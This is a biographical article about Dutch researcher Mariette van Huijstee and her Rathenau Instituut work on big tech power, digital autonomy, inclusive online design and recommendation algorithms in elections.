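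The institute reorganised its research in 2016 by splitting two departments into six project-based teams. One reason was to keep knowledge in the institute when staff leave, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2016*. A coordinator leads each team's researchers and directs work on one or more themes of the work programme. PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition of public organisations that wants a less commercial internet, lists the subject of van Huijstee's team as "Responsible Technology".

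According to her staff page at the Rathenau Instituut, van Huijstee is always looking for ways to bring research to a wider audience and make it useful to policymakers. Examples on the page include the podcast and a workshop format for talking with citizens about the digital environment of the future. The institute also brought the harmful behaviour study to the public in October 2021, through an "Online Safety Test" at Dutch Design Week. Visitors watched an animation with examples of bad behaviour, then discussed their own safety and what the government and platforms should do.

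Her 2012 guide for SOMO had also turned interviews and academic literature into something busy people could use. She gave advice in that guide because she could assume that its readers, who were campaigners, wanted companies to change. Her team's reports tend to offer options for action instead, because they are written for members of parliament, who disagree about whether there is a problem.

She still met a more activist public from time to time. She spoke at the PublicSpaces conferences of 2022 and 2024, the second of which had the title *Taking Back the Internet!*

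## Research coordinator for digitalisation since 2025

Van Huijstee is a research coordinator for digitalisation at the Rathenau Instituut. *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report the institute published in May 2026, lists her as "onderzoekscoördinator". Her staff page still had "theme coordinator" in January 2026, but this is probably an older name for the same job, so the new title does not look like a promotion. A parliamentary programme from February 2025 already lists her as research coordinator, and Linda Kool, a theme coordinator in 2021, also has the newer title in the annual report.

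The annual report also names Rinie van Est, Alexandra Vennekens and Jasper Deuten as research coordinators. Kool works on digitalisation too, so van Huijstee does not run the whole theme. The Rathenau Instituut's work programme for 2025–2026, *Science, Technology, and Innovation in Society*, divides the digitalisation theme into two lines of research. One concerns how new technology affects people and their relationships, for example whether a chatbot that imitates a dead relative helps the bereaved. The other concerns the companies behind the technology, including their business models and social responsibility.

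The programme does not include the name of either line's coordinator. But on its website the institute lists van Huijstee's 2025 reports under the line on companies and Kool's under the other, so van Huijstee almost certainly coordinates the line on companies.

### The round table on digital sovereignty

Much of her recent work is about digital autonomy, a society's ability to choose and control the digital services it depends on. A school that keeps its lessons, marks and email in Google's software has little digital autonomy, because Google can change the software or its terms and the school cannot easily leave. Van Huijstee explained the idea on 16 April 2025 in *Data Morgana*, a talk show on the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5. She said dependence on a few large companies makes it harder for Dutch society to act on its own values.

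Two months earlier, on 13 February, she had discussed the subject with the digital affairs committee of the House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer, at a round table on the government's "digital sovereignty". In this debate, the term means much the same as digital autonomy. The Tweede Kamer's programme, *Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025), lists van Huijstee in the opening session on research, with the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier and Paul Timmers, who studies geopolitics and technology.

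The next session, on cybersecurity, included Petra Oldengarm of Cyberveilig Nederland, the writer and former politician Marietje Schaake and the cybersecurity expert Bert Hubert. The last session included the association of Dutch municipalities, the public-sector IT organisation Wigo4it and three companies: Netcompany, the cloud provider Leafcloud and the internet exchange AMS-IX. None of the big American suppliers was on the list. Van Huijstee's team had already consulted Passchier, Timmers, Hubert and AMS-IX's director, Peter van Burgel, for its own research, so the committee heard partly from people who had helped to inform the institute's view.

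In its *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025), the institute distinguished two roles of the national government. The government uses digital services itself, as an employer and service provider, and it has to guard the public interest in fields such as education, where other organisations do the work. The political debate was mostly about the government's own use of cloud services (storage and computing power rented from a company). But moving every ministry to a Dutch cloud would not reduce a school's dependence on Google or a newspaper's dependence on Facebook.

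The institute's main advice was to connect policy with procurement. A ministry can subsidise a Dutch alternative to Microsoft's software, but the subsidy achieves little if public organisations keep buying from Microsoft. The institute wanted buyers to weigh autonomy alongside price and convenience, and to design tenders that smaller suppliers could realistically win. It also suggested keeping at least one government body, such as a ministry, on a service from a provider outside big tech as a fallback.

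### How five companies became so powerful

The project began in the spring of 2022, and the full research appeared on 9 July 2025. Unlike van Huijstee's earlier main projects, this one was the institute's own idea. It produced two reports, both with her as last author, and a visual overview of how public sectors depend on big tech.

In the background study *Achter de macht van big tech* ("Behind the power of big tech", 2025), Quirine van Eeden, Bart Karstens, Stefan Roolvink and van Huijstee examined what explains the power of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They used a model called the stack, which sorts everything a digital service needs into seven layers, from raw materials and chips to software, data and AI. Drawing on *EuroStack*, a study for the German Bertelsmann Stiftung, they found Amazon in a central position on four layers, Microsoft and Google on three each, and Apple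 and Meta on two each.

Part of the explanation is that digital services improve as they grow. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, and the company can use data on their behaviour to improve the service. This attracts still more people. The companies have also built up money, computing power, data and expertise, which help them enter new markets. A company that runs large data centres, for example, has a head start in AI.

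The companies also deliberately protect their position by buying competitors, expanding into other parts of the supply chain and making it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. Van Eeden and colleagues count political influence among these strategies and point to the companies' closer ties with the Trump administration. They consider the concentration of power unlikely to diminish by itself.

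Van Huijstee knew from her years at SOMO that oil and food companies have long been powerful too. The researchers thought big tech was different because it works across almost every sector, collects data continuously and can steer the behaviour of billions of users through the design of its services. It also sets rules for other businesses. An app developer who dislikes Apple's conditions, for instance, cannot reach iPhone owners through another shop on the same terms.

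Before publication, the institute asked the five companies to check the analysis for factual errors. It corrected several, but the companies and their trade association, NL Digital, also rejected the analysis more broadly. They thought it was biased and exaggerated the companies' similarities, and they complained that the institute had not involved them enough.

Their complaint about similarities is partly justified. As the researchers acknowledge, Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Apple from hardware, and Microsoft from software and cloud services. A rule on personalised advertising would hurt Meta much more than Microsoft. But a hospital that cannot leave its supplier has a similar problem whichever company supplies it, and the research was about that dependence.

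The charge of bias is harder to judge. The team consulted more than fifty experts and policymakers, including a senior researcher at SOMO, but nobody from the five companies appears on the published list. Their perspective came mainly through NL Digital, which sat on the project's advisory committee. The institute ended that membership in the final phase, saying that NL Digital had broken agreements about confidentiality. One of the three remaining advisers was on the institute's board and another was a former board member. None of this shows that the findings are wrong, but a committee more independent of the institute would have made them easier to defend.

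### How to become less dependent

The second report, *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* (2025) ("Setting course for digital autonomy"), was about what to do. In it, van Eeden, Karstens and van Huijstee first describe how public organisations lose control of their core work. These organisations do not know exactly how the technology works, and their IT staff lose technical knowledge as they spend more time managing bought-in services. The organisations also have less control over the systems. For example, Microsoft automatically installed its AI assistant Copilot for users at educational and research institutions without respecting the privacy rules. The choice of suppliers is also narrowing, and a single school or hospital has little bargaining power.

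Some of the risks are more sudden, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals and flights in July 2024. American law also lets authorities demand data from American cloud companies, even when the servers are in Europe. Van Eeden and colleagues cite research that estimates that the risk under one such law, the CLOUD Act, is relatively small. They also cite Hubert's view that the risk under another, which covers intelligence services, is harder to estimate.

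They then compare three strategies. A government can curb the companies' power, as the European Union tries to do with its Digital Markets Act. Public organisations can bargain together for better terms, or they can become more independent by using other suppliers.

In 2021 the data protection authority advised Dutch schools and universities to stop using Google's software because of privacy violations. Two education cooperatives, SURF and SIVON, then negotiated with Google and Microsoft for the whole sector. The companies stopped some of their data collection and agreed not to reuse data for their own purposes without consultation. After another round of talks with Google, SURF concluded in July 2023 that institutions could keep using the software.

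This was a success, and other countries noticed. But in a normal market, the schools could have switched suppliers instead of negotiating collectively for years to make one obey the law. They also still depended on Google afterwards, so the researchers conclude that only the third strategy builds autonomy directly, although the other two can make it easier.

Their options for action fall into four groups:

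| Option | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Buy differently | Treat IT purchases as strategic decisions, keep technical staff and test a realistic plan for leaving a supplier |
| Create a level playing field | Enforce European digital and competition law and require open standards, so that different systems work together |
| Improve knowledge | Find out which organisations depend on which companies, what this costs and what prevents them from switching |
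| Choose a route | Decide politically how much autonomy is desirable and what part the state, the market and Europe should play |

Van Huijstee had given campaigners similar advice about leaving in her 2012 guide, but it is harder for a university to follow than for a campaigner who can walk out of a meeting, because the university has to move thousands of accounts and years of files. Still, there is some evidence that a large move is possible, as the German state of Schleswig-Holstein migrated 30,000 civil servants' computers from Microsoft to open-source alternatives.

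Van Eeden and colleagues admit that switching may cost more at first and that the alternatives may be less convenient. This gives schools a reason to wait, because those that switch early lose time and annoy their teachers, while later customers benefit from the improved product. Organisations can share the burden by buying together, as the researchers recommend. But they also note that large bundled tenders favour big tech, so joint purchasing could make matters worse unless the buyers write the tender with smaller suppliers in mind.

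They don't want to replace American tech giants with a European one either, because a school could become just as dependent on it. They leave politicians to choose the final goal, which could range from an emergency email system for one sector to European companies on every layer of the stack. They also ask whether some services need to be digital at all.

### What followed

The effect of this work is unclear. In June 2025, a month before the reports, the House adopted a motion that at least 30% of the government's cloud should be Dutch or European by 2029. Van Huijstee's appearance in February may have helped, but so may several critical reports by others, including one from the national audit office.

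In *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie* (2026), a message to parliament for a debate on 8 April 2026, the Rathenau Instituut observed that dependence on the United States seemed to be growing in the short term. Its examples included the tax authority and the House of Representatives moving to American cloud services, and a takeover affecting DigiD, the system Dutch people use to log in to public services.

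The message reprinted the options from the July report and added three recommendations. Parliament should get a better view of dependencies and planned takeovers, and find out whether procurement law already allows buyers to give alternative suppliers a fair chance. Some experts thought the law left plenty of unused room for this, while others feared that broader criteria would amount to illegal favouritism towards European companies. The institute also wanted teachers, care workers and translators to have a say in AI policy, where it thought the business perspective dominated.

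In 2025 the Rathenau Instituut's board noted that the institute's own IT was vulnerable and decided to discuss joint steps with its parent organisation, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences.

The research firm Dialogic (2026) built on the background study in a July 2026 report about big tech in education, culture and science. The firm examined opportunities and risks using five groups of values: justice, humanity, autonomy, quality and security.

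### Designing a safer internet

Van Huijstee's third report of 2025, *Inclusief online* ("Inclusive online"), came out on 28 August (Nieuwenhuizen, Nieuwenhuis, van Eeden and van Huijstee, 2025). She and her co-authors asked how designers could make apps and online environments in which people feel free and safe. SIDN Fonds, a Dutch internet fund, paid part of the cost.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues studied more than 130 publications and spoke to thirty experts, including designers, scientists and platform employees. They also held sessions, together with a design studio, with LGBTIQ+ people, who face disproportionate harmful behaviour and exclusion online. The project produced speculative prototypes that show what a different internet might look like. These are useful for discussion, but only a working app with many users could show whether people behave better in it.

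They concluded that "who designs, determines". The institute compares online design choices with street lighting, which affects whether people feel safe outside. On an app, the equivalent might be control over who can read a message, or being able to talk to a human moderator. Van Huijstee's 2021 study of harmful behaviour had already traced part of the problem to platform design, and the new report looked more closely at what designers could do about it.

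Some of those choices follow from how a platform makes money. In *Digitale inclusie*, a message to parliament from September 2025, the Rathenau Instituut explained that platforms selling personalised advertisements need to track users and hold their attention. A designer who wants a calmer app may therefore have to argue with the sales department. The institute recommended, among other things, measures on content moderation, meaning how platforms decide which posts to remove or restrict, and better enforcement of existing laws. Moderation can remove a threat after someone posts it, but the platform still has a financial reason to hold people's attention.

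### Elections and recommendation algorithms

Her next report also focused on design. In September 2025 the digital affairs committee asked the institute to investigate whether social media's recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts each user sees, could help someone interfere in elections. The Tweede Kamer referred to Romania, where the constitutional court had ordered a rerun of the 2024 presidential election partly because of a campaign on TikTok. The Netherlands was due to hold elections in October 2025 and March 2026.

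After the October election, the institute sent parliament its first findings. It reported that outsiders without access to the platforms' internal data could hardly tell whether anyone had interfered in a coordinated way, and suggested that members of parliament ask the platforms to publish their own evaluations of the election.

The full report, *Scrollend naar de stembus* ("Scrolling to the ballot box"), appeared on 11 March 2026. Luuk Ex, van Eeden, Wouter Nieuwenhuizen and van Huijstee wrote it, with help from Joost Gerritsen. Many algorithms favour posts that get many reactions, and hostile actors can exploit this to reach a large audience. For example, they might use hundreds of fake accounts to like a candidate's video, so that the algorithm treats it as popular and shows it to real voters.

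Platforms have rules against such campaigns, but experts told the researchers that the companies did not seem to be taking even simple measures, such as removing fake accounts. The research shows that the opportunity exists, but not that anyone used it to change a Dutch result.

The government sent its response to parliament on 1 June 2026, in the *Commissiebrief Sociale Media en Inmenging* (2026). By then the debate had shifted to a ban on recommendation algorithms, which the coalition parties D66, VVD and CDA had included in their agreement in January. That June the Rathenau Instituut advised parliament to redesign the algorithms instead, because a ban could conflict with freedom of expression. A ban would also need to specify which kinds of recommendation it covers, since a platform has to put posts in some order.

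### Roles outside the institute

Van Huijstee is a member of the scientific council of Network Media Literacy, a Dutch network that helps people use media critically and safely, according to her Rathenau Instituut staff page. The page does not include the date she joined.

She also spoke at PublicSpaces' 2025 conference, *Shaping our Digital Future*, according to the organisation's speaker page, *Mariette van Huijstee*. Her team interviewed the coalition's chair, Geert-Jan Bogaerts, among other experts, about digital dependence, and the July report refers buyers to PublicSpaces' list of alternative digital services.
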